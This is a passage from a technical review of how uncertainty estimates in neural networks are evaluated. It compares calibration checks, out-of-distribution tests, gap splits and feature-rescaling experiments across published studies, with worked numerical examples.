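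The simulation used f(x) = (2x − 1)³ with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. Most inputs clustered around −0.4 and 0.3, with few between −0.2 and 0.1. Each method was trained on 250 points and tested on 1,000.

For the bootstrap, they trained 50 networks, each on a random resample of the training data. They estimated one noise variance for all inputs from a small validation set by subtracting the part explained by the networks' disagreement from the squared error. For Monte Carlo dropout, they used 100 passes through one network and again a constant noise variance. They searched jointly for the dropout rate and noise variance that gave 68% prediction intervals the right coverage on held-out training data.

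The 80% prediction intervals contained 83.1% of the test outcomes with dropout and 86.8% with the bootstrap. Dropout was closer to 80%, so anyone choosing by coverage would have picked it. But the bootstrap looked better in a plot of the confidence intervals. Its intervals were wide around 0, where there were few data, and narrow in the two clusters, while dropout's showed the opposite pattern.

The coverage score could miss this for two reasons. First, noise dominates the prediction intervals. If the ensemble spread at some input doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the confidence interval becomes twice as wide, but the predictive standard deviation rises only about 8%, from 0.206 to 0.224. Second, few test points lie where data are scarce. If 5% of them do, and coverage there drops from 80% to 60%, total coverage drops by one percentage point.

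Dropout also had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had tuned it for coverage. They point out that with a single output, adjusting these two settings can bring coverage close to almost any level on data like the training data. Good coverage on a similar test set is therefore unsurprising and weak evidence that the epistemic part is right.

The figures of 83.1% and 86.8% come from a single run. The researchers repeated the simulation 100 times, and both methods had reasonable coverage in every run, so coverage does not always rank dropout higher in this simulation. The more robust finding is that coverage does not reveal the difference between the methods. The repeated runs confirmed that dropout's confidence intervals were inaccurate between −0.2 and 0.1.

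An OOD test that measured the ensemble spread on shifted inputs from the sparse region would have revealed it. If the test had used the predictive standard deviation instead, the constant noise term would have made the difference between the regions smaller but would not have reversed it. Neither version would have required outcomes or knowledge of f.

### Why one dataset is not enough

Knowing f makes it possible to count how often the confidence intervals contain the true curve, but Sluijterman and colleagues show with a one-parameter model that this count can also mislead. Suppose the truth is y = ax plus noise, and a perfect method produces a 95% confidence interval for a. Multiplying both ends by x gives a confidence interval for the line at x.

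Suppose the true a is 2. If the interval for a runs from 1.9 to 2.2, the interval at x = 10 runs from 19 to 22 and contains the true value, 20, as do the intervals at every other x for their own true values. If another dataset gives an interval for a from 2.1 to 2.4, the interval for the line misses the true value at every x except 0. Coverage of the line is therefore 100% for about 95 datasets in 100 and essentially 0% for the other five, even though the method is perfect. Using a thousand test points does not help, because their intervals all depend on the same estimate of a.

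Neural networks have many more parameters, so their errors at different inputs are less strongly linked, but the same problem remains in a weaker form. With evenly spread inputs and 1,000 training points, coverage of the true curve varied widely from one simulated dataset to the next.

An OOD comparison avoids this problem in the one-parameter model. The width of the interval for the line is proportional to the distance of x from 0, so with any dataset it is ten times as wide at x = 10 as at x = 1. The comparison would therefore give the same result for the five bad datasets as for the others, but it also would not reveal that the intervals from the bad datasets miss the line.

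To address this, Sluijterman and colleagues propose repeating the whole experiment. They keep the inputs fixed, simulate new outcomes 100 times, and retrain the model each time. For each input, they calculate the fraction of the 100 intervals that contain the true value. Because they know the noise distribution, they can also calculate the exact probability that a new outcome falls in each prediction interval, instead of drawing one outcome and checking. They summarise the results with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the coverage at each input and the intended coverage. This score equals the squared error of the average coverage plus the variance of coverage between inputs, which ordinary coverage doesn't reflect because it is only an average.

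In another of their simulations, this score favoured dropout, although the bootstrap had better average coverage. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 + x², but both methods assumed it was constant. The 90% prediction intervals covered 86% of outcomes on average with the bootstrap and 83% with dropout, but the bootstrap's Brier score was worse, at 0.011 against 0.005. Subtracting the squared error of the bootstrap's average coverage, 0.04², from 0.011 leaves a variance of about 0.009, which means that its coverage at individual inputs typically differed from its average by about ten percentage points. Most of dropout's score came from intervals that were slightly too narrow overall.

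The researchers also built a simulation from real data on house prices in Boston. They fitted one random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to the prices and treated it as the true function. They fitted a second to the squared errors and treated it as the noise variance, then generated new prices from the two. Coverage of the 80% prediction intervals was slightly high but close to 80% in most runs, although the intervals were too wide or too narrow at almost every individual input. For the confidence intervals, dropout had a Brier score of 0.042 and the bootstrap 0.147, and dropout's intervals were more than twice as wide on average. These results are evidence against treating the two-cluster simulation as a general verdict on dropout, but they support the narrower claim that coverage on one test set is a poor guide to how intervals behave at particular inputs.

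Repeated simulation measures more than coverage or an OOD test does, but it requires a known function and many rounds of training. Wibbeke and colleagues note that requiring a known function severely limits its use on real problems.

### The case for OOD tests

*Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) concludes that OOD tests are the better available way to judge epistemic uncertainty. The paper defines epistemic uncertainty through the set of all networks that fit the training data acceptably, so a good estimate at a given input should reflect the full range of those networks' predictions. Coverage and log-likelihood instead depend on whether the model gave enough probability to the outcome that occurred. A model can do so and still leave out many other outcomes that the training data do not rule out.

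Nobody can list all the networks that fit the data, so the range cannot serve directly as a standard. De Mathelin and colleagues describe OOD detection as a common proxy, based on the assumption that epistemic uncertainty should be larger on OOD inputs.

The MaxWEnt paper illustrates the problem with a model that counts vehicles in camera images. After 17:30, water drops on the lens hid many cars, and the human annotator counted only the visible ones. A deep ensemble was fairly confident, and its counts nearly matched the annotator's. MaxWEnt gave a large variance. The researchers expect the ensemble to score better on log-likelihood or coverage, even though nobody could have counted the vehicles accurately from those images. Part of the trouble is that the recorded counts are wrong, which would distort any score that uses them. An OOD test avoids this because it doesn't use recorded outcomes.

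They also argue that calibration on ordinary data affects how people build models. Researchers usually choose settings such as the dropout rate by the log-likelihood on held-out ordinary data. With plenty of training data, epistemic uncertainty on such inputs is negligible next to the noise, so estimating it badly has almost no effect on the log-likelihood. Letting the weights vary more usually makes ordinary predictions slightly worse. The selection therefore favours models whose weights vary little, and their predictions for an OOD input can vary too little as well.

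An OOD test sets no upper limit on uncertainty, which is the weakness of this position. MaxWEnt trains a distribution over weights to be as spread out as possible while still fitting the data. In a one-dimensional example, one version's uncertainty became very large just outside the training range. The researchers acknowledge that this might look like an overestimate, but consider it correct under their definition, because some network that fits the data does make extreme predictions there. A user who expects a smooth curve would find such error bars useless. The researchers suggest limiting the weights to express that expectation, but an OOD test cannot determine where to set the limit.

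The same example also shows the opposite error. A deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network all had larger uncertainty outside the training data than inside it, so they would pass an OOD test, even though a significant part of the true curve lay outside their intervals.

### Calibrated networks that are certain far from the data

In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser ran both kinds of check on the same models. They used binary classification, where a model estimates the probability that a point belongs to class 1. Each point had two coordinates, and its class depended only on its distance from the origin. The researchers designed the data, so they knew the true probability at every point.

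The simulation compared six methods. Four used neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble trained with a loss that encourages disagreement, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, which uses a single network. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates how densely the points of each class fill the space. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of a model's estimated probability, such as the spread across an ensemble's members.

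They created two datasets. Most points lay within a distance of 30 in one and 20 in the other. The OOD inputs lay at distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000. All six methods were reasonably well calibrated on most of the ordinary data, and calibration improved with more training data. On the OOD inputs, the ReLU networks usually gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, with a standard deviation close to 0. The Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 and a high standard deviation. The mixture model also had high uncertainty, but its probabilities drifted away from 0.5 with more training data, which the researchers suspect was a numerical problem.

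The networks behave this way because ReLU networks extrapolate along straight lines, so their raw output keeps growing with distance when they are far from the data. The last step of a classifier turns a large raw output into a probability near 0 or 1. If all members of an ensemble extrapolate towards the same class, their probabilities can barely differ. When the average probability is 0.999, the standard deviation across members cannot exceed √(0.999 × 0.001), or about 0.03.

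Grefsrud and colleagues tried many other settings. Some raised the uncertainty on OOD inputs, but those networks also did worse on ordinary ones. Replacing ReLU with tanh, whose output is bounded, sometimes raised the uncertainty without reducing accuracy, but not consistently across datasets and amounts of training data.

They also give a reason to expect some conflict between calibration and caution. Suppose a model has seen N cases in some region, of which s belonged to class 1. A standard Bayesian estimate of the probability of class 1 is

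(s + α) / (N + 2α)

where α sets the strength of a prior centred on 0.5. With α = 0, the estimate is simply the observed frequency s/N, which is correct on average over repeated datasets. But after a single case of class 1, it gives a probability of 1 and a variance of 0. With α = 1, the estimate after that one case is 2/3, and with no data at all it is 0.5. This is more cautious but no longer correct on average. The difference disappears as N grows, so it matters only where data are scarce, and there are too few test points in such places to affect a calibration score for the whole dataset.

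Being cautious can make calibration worse. On one dataset, the networks gave near-certain probabilities in the sparse outer part of the ordinary data, and these almost exactly matched the true probabilities. The Gaussian process and the mixture model stayed closer to 0.5 there. The networks were right because their way of extrapolating happened to suit that dataset. It didn't suit the other dataset, where their estimates in the outer part were wrong.

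The researchers warn against generalising beyond their three small artificial datasets, the third of which had two identical classes. The result does not carry over directly to regression, where the output isn't bounded between 0 and 1. But it does show that a trained model can be well calibrated on ordinary inputs and still have almost no predictive uncertainty on inputs far from all of its training data.

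### Rescaling every standard deviation

Conversely, an OOD comparison can fail to detect poor calibration. Multiplying every standard deviation of a perfectly calibrated model with Gaussian forecasts by ten raises its uncertainty by the same factor on ordinary and shifted inputs, so the AUROC, the ratio of the means and the rank correlation with distance all stay the same. But the 80% prediction intervals widen from 1.28 to 12.8 of the original standard deviations in each direction and contain practically every outcome. The average negative log-likelihood rises by 1.8. Dividing by ten instead also leaves the OOD comparison unchanged, but the 80% intervals then contain only about 10% of outcomes.

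This kind of error is easy to correct with labelled data. Levi and colleagues did so for a network that draws boxes around objects in road photographs. They multiplied all of its standard deviations by one factor, and the best factors were between 1.1 and 1.2. For the vertical position of the box, ENCE fell from 25.4% to 4.7%. The coefficient of variation did not change, because every standard deviation grew by the same proportion.

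Relabelling quantiles has the same limitation when the forecasts are Gaussian, because it widens or narrows them all by the same factor. Either repair can therefore give a model good calibration on ordinary data without changing whether its predictive standard deviation rises on OOD inputs.

| Fault | Calibration check on ordinary data | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Every standard deviation is ten times too large | Detects it | Misses it |
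| The forecast is the same for every input | Misses it | Detects it |
| Standard deviations are random, then recalibrated | Misses it, unless it groups cases by predicted variance | Detects it |
| Ensemble spread narrows where data are scarce | Usually misses it | Detects it if the shifted inputs come from there |
| Uncertainty rises on shifted inputs by the wrong amount | Misses it | Misses it |

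An ideal forecaster would pass every calibration check but could fail an OOD test. It knows the true curve, so it has no epistemic uncertainty. Because the noise in the two-cluster simulation is the same everywhere, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.2 at every input, including those where a network would have no data. The rise in uncertainty that an OOD test checks for is appropriate only for a model that had to learn the curve from limited data.

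When outcomes are available for the shifted inputs, a researcher can combine the two approaches. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) reports how much the squared error, the predictive variance and the CRPS each change between ordinary and OOD inputs. With good estimates, the error and CRPS should increase slightly and the variance should increase a lot. The CRPS penalizes forecasts that are much wider than their errors justify, which the variance comparison does not do. Coverage on shifted data, discussed later with image regression, serves a similar purpose.

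## A gap between two clusters of training data

The cubic curve test uses inputs beyond the range of the training data. An input can also lie inside that range but far from every training point, for example when a dataset contains small and large houses but no medium ones. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested whether uncertainty rises in such gaps. They also proved that it sometimes cannot rise there under one popular approximation.

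### A sine wave observed in two clusters

The researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a sine wave and observed it at two separate clusters of inputs. Their model was a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, and they fixed its noise level at the true value. They compared four ways of approximating the posterior distribution over the weights:

- Mean-field variational inference fits a separate, independent Gaussian to each weight.
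- Full-covariance variational inference fits one joint Gaussian to all the weights, including their correlations. This network has 151 weights and biases, so the joint Gaussian has 11,476 variances and covariances, compared with 151 variances for mean-field.
- The linearised Laplace approximation starts with ordinary training, which finds the most probable weights. It fits a joint Gaussian around them, matching the curvature of the posterior there, and then treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes in the weights.
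- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow sampling method introduced earlier, serves as the reference.

Mean-field variational inference gave error bars about as wide in the gap as at the data. Full-covariance variational inference gave error bars that widened in the gap but were also slightly too wide at the data. The linearised Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo both gave narrow error bars at the two clusters and wider ones between them.

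All four methods used the same kind of network and the same data, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to the exact posterior. Its error bars widened in the gap, so a network of 50 tanh units can be uncertain there, and the mean-field approximation had lost that uncertainty. Unlike most OOD tests, this comparison also indicates roughly how large the rise in uncertainty should be, at least for the chosen prior.

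### Why variance cannot peak in the gap

The proof concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. With a single input x, its output is

f(x) = Σ wᵢ φ(aᵢ(x)) + b, where aᵢ(x) = uᵢx + vᵢ

Here φ(a) is a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof assumes that the input weights uᵢ and biases vᵢ are fixed, and that the output weights wᵢ and bias b are random and independent of one another. Their distributions need not be Gaussian. Foong and colleagues prove the result using second derivatives, but it also follows in four short steps.

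1. At a given x, every φ(aᵢ(x)) is a fixed number. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, so Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) φ(aᵢ(x))² + Var(b).
2. The function φ(a)² is 0 for negative a and a² for positive a. Its slope never decreases, so it is convex. Because aᵢ(x) is a straight line in x, φ(aᵢ(x))² is also convex in x.
3. No variance is negative, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function. Var f(x) is therefore convex.
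4. Between two points, a convex function never rises above the straight line that joins its values at those points. The variance at any input between x₁ and x₂ therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at x₁ and x₂.

If the variance is low at both clusters, it must be low everywhere between them. With several inputs, the same holds along any straight line through the input space.

A small example shows why correlations between weights matter. Let f(x) = w₁φ(x + 1) + w₂φ(x), where w₁ has variance 1 and w₂ has variance 4, and suppose the data lie at x = −1 and x = 1. If the weights are independent, the variance of f(x) is 0 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1. If w₂ always equals −2w₁, the variances are 0, 1 and 0, so the function is uncertain in the gap but not at the data points.

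Foong and colleagues explain the failure in a similar way. Many networks fit both clusters but bend at different places between them. Moving a bend without spoiling the fit requires matching changes in other weights. Independent weights cannot change together, so any randomness that widens the error bars in the gap also disturbs the fit at the data. Training therefore tends to keep the randomness small and switch off some hidden units.

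The theorem does not cover the sine-wave experiment, because the square of tanh levels off at 1 and so is not convex, and because the input weights were random as well as the output weights. To test which assumptions matter, the researchers trained three ReLU networks on the same data. With independent output weights and fixed input weights, the variance was convex, as the theorem requires. It was also convex when the input weights were random and independent, which the theorem does not cover. When the input weights were fixed but the output weights were correlated and jointly Gaussian, the variance rose in the gap. The restriction to convex variance therefore comes from the independence of the output weights.

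The theorem covers Monte Carlo dropout in a network with one hidden ReLU layer, provided that only the hidden units are dropped, because dropout then switches each unit's contribution on or off independently. This may help explain why dropout's confidence intervals were narrowest where data were scarce in the previous section's two-cluster simulation.

The theorem does not apply to deeper networks. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves that dropout networks with two or more hidden layers can come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean and variance function on a bounded region. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In the tests on real data described next, mean-field networks with two hidden layers still failed badly.

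### Gaps in real datasets

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues split their ten regression datasets at random, but Foong and colleagues made "gap splits" from nine of them, one for each feature in a dataset. For each split, they sorted the data by that feature, held out the middle third as the test set and trained on the outer two thirds.

Every test input in a gap split is a real record, so it is plausible and has a recorded outcome. The researchers used these outcomes to calculate the average log-likelihood. They looked for a method that scored well on random splits and avoided extremely poor scores on gap splits. On the gap splits, mean-field variational inference and linearised Laplace had comparable scores on seven of the nine datasets. Their scores differed greatly on the other two, which describe the energy efficiency of buildings and the propulsion of naval ships. The table gives the results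 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Energy, random splits | Energy, gap splits | Naval, random splits | Naval, gap splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no weight uncertainty | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field variational inference | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| Full-covariance variational inference | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |
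| Laplace, sampled | −2.77 | −14.1 | 3.19 | 2.2 |
| Laplace, linearised | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

Mean-field inference did about as badly as a network with no weight uncertainty. With ReLU units its naval score was even lower, at −1,962, and a second hidden layer raised it only to −1,119. If a model's forecasts are Gaussian, calibrated on the random splits and no wider in the gap, a drop from 5.79 to −385.3 means that its typical error in the gap was about 28 times the predicted standard deviation.

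Foong and colleagues concluded that only linearised Laplace met both of their requirements. But the same calculation for its naval score gives a typical error of almost seven standard deviations, so its forecasts were also much too narrow on that dataset. The mean-field energy score of −100.2 has a standard error of 59, which suggests that a few splits account for most of the failure.

The naval results also show why log-likelihood cannot replace an OOD test. Full-covariance inference and sampled Laplace, which draws weights from the Laplace Gaussian without the linear approximation, had the best log-likelihoods in the gap. On random splits, however, they typically gave the true outcome a probability density 20 to 25 times lower than linearised Laplace did. Forecasts that are wide everywhere would produce this pattern, because their log-likelihood falls little when errors grow, so the results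 do not establish that uncertainty rose in the gap.

### Measuring the rise directly

Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020) give a clearer example of the problem with log-likelihood in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*. They fitted two neural linear models to a curve with a gap in the data. In these models, a network computes features from the input and a Bayesian linear regression predicts the outcome from those features. Only one model's uncertainty rose in the gap. The other had a slightly higher test log-likelihood, so a researcher choosing by log-likelihood would have picked it.

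The two models differed in the penalty on large weights during training. Features that vary in the gap require larger weights but do not improve the fit to the data, so the penalty tends to remove them. Without a penalty, whether the features varied in the gap depended on the random starting weights. The researchers proposed a training method called LUNA to produce this variation more reliably. It trains several outputs on the same features and rewards them for fitting the data while having different slopes. It then discards these outputs and fits the Bayesian regression on the features.

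Thakur and colleagues changed the gap splits in two ways for their tests on real data. First, they made gaps only in features that correlate strongly with the outcome. If house numbers have no effect on prices, a model need not be less certain about the price of a house whose number falls in a gap. Foong and colleagues had made gaps in every feature, so uncertainty may not have needed to rise in some of them.

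A feature's correlation with the outcome is an imperfect guide to its relevance. If y = x² and x is spread evenly around 0, the correlation between them is 0, but a gap in x would still leave part of the curve unknown. A feature can also correlate with the outcome but add no information beyond that in the other features.

Second, they measured epistemic uncertainty itself, as the predictive standard deviation without the noise term. They compared its average in the gap with its average on held-out data from outside the gap. The table shows the relative change for six gaps in three datasets, so +100% means that uncertainty doubled. (The formula in the paper divides by the value in the gap, which could never give more than 100%. The divisor was probably the value outside it.)

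| Dataset and feature with the gap | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Mean-field inference | Gaussian process | Neural linear model | LUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yachts: Froude number (relative speed) | +27% | −52% | −10% | +72% | +24% | +59% |
| Concrete: cement | +121% | +7% | −18% | +76% | −6% | +56% |
| Concrete: superplasticizer | +163% | +12% | +11% | +119% | +5% | +416% |
| Boston houses: rooms | −6% | −16% | −14% | −16% | −7% | −11% |
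| Boston houses: lower-status residents | +19% | −12% | −32% | −2% | −6% | +29% |
| Boston houses: pupils per teacher | +40% | −5% | +20% | +18% | −4% | +61% |

Only the deep ensemble and LUNA had higher uncertainty in five of the six gaps by at least one standard deviation across repeated splits. But the deep ensemble's uncertainty stayed low in the gap on an artificial cubic curve with no training data between −2 and 2. LUNA, linearised Laplace and an ensemble that pulls each network towards its own random reference weights came closest to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on that curve. The researchers tuned that last ensemble by hand to get good uncertainty in the gap, so its result is weaker evidence.

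No method was more uncertain about houses in the number-of-rooms gap than about ordinary test houses. This gap, which *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Lorsung, 2021) calls "uniquely challenging", may hardly be a gap. A Gaussian process's epistemic uncertainty depends on how similar an input is to the training inputs, and it was 16% lower for houses in the gap than for ordinary test houses. This suggests that the houses in the gap were more similar to the training data.

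This result could come from the way gap splits are made. If a feature has a Gaussian distribution, its middle third is less than 0.9 standard deviations wide, while the outer thirds include all the extreme values. The houses in the gap can also resemble training houses in every other feature. A gap split may therefore not contain unfamiliar inputs, and a method can fail this version of the test because its uncertainty correctly stays low.

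Gaps are also hard to see in data with many features. Lorsung plotted a model's uncertainty on concrete data with a gap in cement content. Uncertainty clearly rose in the gap when the horizontal axis was cement content. When the axis was water content, some points still had higher uncertainty, but there was no clear pattern.

Gap splits have labels, so Thakur and colleagues could also compare errors inside and outside each gap. Dropout clearly failed on the yacht data, where its typical error rose from 0.89 outside the gaps to 6.78 inside them while its uncertainty halved. The ensemble's error on the same data fell from 0.84 to 0.40 while its uncertainty rose by 27%. That rise is not necessarily a mistake, since the networks may have predicted correctly in the gaps without any training data there to confirm their predictions.

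The dropout failure showed up in the log-likelihood, which fell from −1.1 to −32.5. But in the superplasticizer gap, log-likelihood was nearly the same for the ordinary neural linear model (−4.29) and LUNA (−4.28), although uncertainty rose by 5% for the ordinary model and 416% for LUNA. LUNA's predictions there were less accurate, with a typical error of 10.1 against 8.5, which probably cancelled the benefit of its wider forecasts.

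### Gap tests in 2026

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) used gap splits to choose an uncertainty estimate for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and can use uncertainty to decide what to try next. They made ten gap splits for each of eight regression datasets, taking the features in order regardless of relevance.

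They dealt with irrelevant features at the scoring stage instead. From each gap they kept only the "misfit" points, where the prediction error was larger than 90% of the errors on ordinary test points. If a gap does not affect the predictions, few of its points are kept. They then calculated the AUROC for using uncertainty to separate the misfit points from the ordinary ones. The score therefore measures whether uncertainty is high on unfamiliar inputs that the model gets wrong. This is narrower than the usual OOD test, and it requires labels.

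The comparison included a version of the bootstrap, an ensemble of ten networks trained with random weights on the data points. The other methods add a fixed random function to each ensemble member and train a second function to cancel it at the training inputs. Away from the data the cancellation is incomplete, and the remainder differs between members, so their predictions spread out. The fixed function was either a random ReLU network or a sum of random cosine waves. The length scale controls how quickly the waves vary, and the table uses the shorter of the two length scales in the paper's results.

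| Dataset | Bootstrapped ensemble | Random ReLU networks | Random waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Yacht | 0.922 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| Energy | 0.896 | 0.816 | 0.847 |
| Concrete | 0.762 | 0.869 | 0.924 |
| Protein | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.779 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.575 | 0.537 | 0.603 |
| Power | 0.557 | 0.608 | 0.907 |
| Wine | 0.532 | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mean | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.844 |

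All three methods separated the naval points almost perfectly, even though mean-field inference failed badly on that dataset in 2019. The gap in the naval data is therefore easy to detect, at least where it causes large errors. The bootstrapped ensemble was close to chance on the wine and power data, where random waves helped most.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues ran a simpler test that suggests why the waves help. They drew curves from a Gaussian process and placed the training points in three tight clusters. Uncertainty collapsed between the clusters for the bootstrapped ensemble and the random ReLU networks, but not for the random waves. The random ReLU functions were nearly straight lines over the whole range, so cancelling one at the clusters also cancelled it in between. The waves can vary within the gap, like the tent in the earlier example.

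The bootstrapped ensemble still had an AUROC of 0.931 on this artificial task. This may be partly because the test points covered the whole range, including the areas beyond the outermost clusters. AUROC also doesn't measure how much the uncertainty rises.

The random waves were best at flagging points in the gaps, but their uncertainty tracked the size of the errors less closely than the bootstrapped ensemble's did. Over ordinary and gap points together, the mean correlation between uncertainty and error size was 0.18 for the random waves and 0.30 for the ensemble, both of which are low. The researchers had no noise-free outcomes for the real datasets, so they measured errors against a network trained on all the data, including the gap.

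A method that detects distant inputs may not detect inputs in a gap. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained 17 methods on white wines and tested whether their epistemic uncertainty was higher on red ones. Most red wines lay far from the training data, and a deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.97 and a variational Gaussian process 0.98. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the ensemble's AUROC fell to 0.67, the highest of any method, and the Gaussian process's fell to 0.53. Points in a gap are often no farther from the centre of the data than ordinary points, so a high score on distant inputs is weak evidence that a method's uncertainty would rise in a gap.

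## Intensive-care records with one measurement rescaled

Gap splits use existing records, which may not lie far from the training data. Multiplying one measurement in ordinary records by a large number can create much more distant inputs. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) did this with intensive-care records in *Trust Issues*. Most of the models they tested tended to be less uncertain about the altered records than about the real ones, and this tendency grew stronger as the multiplier increased.

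### The records and the models

The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The data came from two public databases. MIMIC-III, from a hospital in Boston, supplied 21,139 stays with a mortality rate of 13.2%. eICU, from hospitals across the United States, supplied 38,072 stays with a mortality rate of 12.5%.

The researchers kept 14 clinical variables that appear in both databases, such as heart rate, body temperature and blood glucose. They took seven overlapping stretches of each variable's record, including the whole series and its first 10%. For each stretch they calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements. This gave 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 features. They standardised each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and replaced missing values with the mean.

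The networks were classifiers. Each had one raw output z, which a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turned into a probability of death. The comparison included:

- a single network, with and without recalibrated probabilities
- logistic regression, which has no hidden layers
- Monte Carlo dropout
- Bayes-by-Backprop, a form of variational inference
- a standard ensemble
- a bootstrapped ensemble
- an anchored ensemble, which pulls each network towards its own random reference weights

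Two other models did not predict mortality and measured only how unusual a record was. An autoencoder compresses a record and reconstructs it, and the reconstruction error is the uncertainty score. Probabilistic principal component analysis fits a simple distribution to the training records and scores a new record by its probability under that distribution.

Most of the classifiers predicted mortality about equally well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85. Bayes-by-Backprop reached only 0.63 on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU.

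For models that give several predictions, the researchers used three uncertainty scores: the standard deviation of the predicted probability of death, the entropy of the average prediction, and mutual information. The standard deviation is similar to the ensemble spread of a regression model, but it measures differences between probabilities rather than between raw outputs.

### Multiplying one feature

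The researchers picked a feature at random and multiplied it by 10 for every patient in the test set, leaving the other 587 features unchanged. They then used AUROC to measure how well predictive uncertainty separated the altered records from the originals. They repeated this for 100 randomly chosen features and averaged the results. They did the same with factors of 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

For most models, the AUROC fell to well below 0.5 as the factor grew, whereas a good uncertainty estimate would make it rise towards 1. This happened with every uncertainty score the researchers used, and the pattern was similar on both databases. The exceptions were the autoencoder, probabilistic principal component analysis, the anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop.

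Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) found the same pattern earlier, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*. They rescaled 30 randomly chosen features, one at a time, in a version of MIMIC-III with 714 features, and measured uncertainty by entropy. A five-network ensemble became more certain on average when a feature was rescaled, and only a variational autoencoder reliably detected the altered records. In a second dataset, on bank customers, an ensemble of logistic regressions had an extremely low AUROC. More flexible models and smaller training sets did not remove the regions of high confidence far from the data.

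### Straight lines far from the data

As long as none of its units switches between zero and positive output, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions. A straight path cannot leave a convex region and enter it again, so an input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays in a single region. From there on, the raw output is

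z = a + b·t

where t is the value of the rescaled feature, b is the network's slope in that region, and a includes the contribution of all the other features.

Each network in an ensemble has its own a and b. If the slopes differ, the raw outputs move apart in proportion to t. A classifier, however, converts these outputs to probabilities with a sigmoid, which is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs.

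Suppose three networks have raw outputs of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for a patient, and a is 0 for each, so their outputs grow in proportion to the feature.

| | Original record | Feature multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 8, 10, 12 |
| Standard deviation of raw outputs | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Probabilities | 0.690, 0.731, 0.769 | 0.99966, 0.99995, 0.99999 |
| Standard deviation of probabilities | 0.032 | 0.00015 |
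| Entropy of the average probability | 0.58 | 0.0013 |

If the raw outputs are predictions of a quantity, such as length of stay, the ensemble spread rises tenfold and the model passes the OOD test. If the same outputs go through a sigmoid, the standard deviation falls by a factor of more than 200 and the model fails. The intensive-care results for classifiers therefore cannot be assumed to hold for regression.

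The cause is the limit described earlier on how much probabilities near 0 or 1 can vary. Toure and Stephens (2026) call this limit "boundary suppression" in *Not Just How Much, But Where*.

A regression ensemble passes only if its members' predictions have different slopes. The ensemble described earlier did not meet this condition, because its members all extrapolated in the same direction. The predicted variance is also extrapolated far from the data and can shrink towards 0, so a reliable rise in uncertainty would have to come from the spread of the members' means.

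With 588 features, a single feature usually contributes little to the raw output, so multiplying it by a small factor may have little effect. Suppose a feature contributes 0.02 to a total of −2, and no unit switches on or off as the feature grows. Multiplying the feature by 10 changes the total to −1.82. Multiplying it by 100 changes the total to −0.02, which gives a probability close to 0.5 and nearly the highest possible entropy. Multiplying it by 10,000 changes the total to about 198, which gives a probability of almost exactly 1. Uncertainty can therefore rise and then fall as the factor increases, so the test's result depends on the factor chosen.

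### When the networks disagree in sign

The probabilities in the example converge because all three raw outputs are positive. If the first output is −0.8 instead of 0.8, the standard deviation of the probabilities rises from 0.21 for the original record to 0.47 after a tenfold rescaling. It stays there for any larger factor, because one probability is practically 0 and the other two are practically 1.

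If a share q of the networks ends at a probability of 1 and the rest at 0, the standard deviation of their predictions is √(q(1 − q)). With five networks, the standard deviation can therefore end at only three values: 0 if all the networks agree, 0.40 if one differs from the other four, and 0.49 if two differ from the other three.

This gives a simple estimate of the AUROC for very large factors. If the altered records on which the networks disagree in sign score higher than every ordinary record, and all other altered records score lower, the AUROC equals the share of altered records with disagreement. Disagreement on 20% of them gives an AUROC of 0.20, and the networks would have to disagree on more than half for it to exceed 0.5, the value expected by chance. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore suggests that the networks usually extrapolated towards the same outcome.

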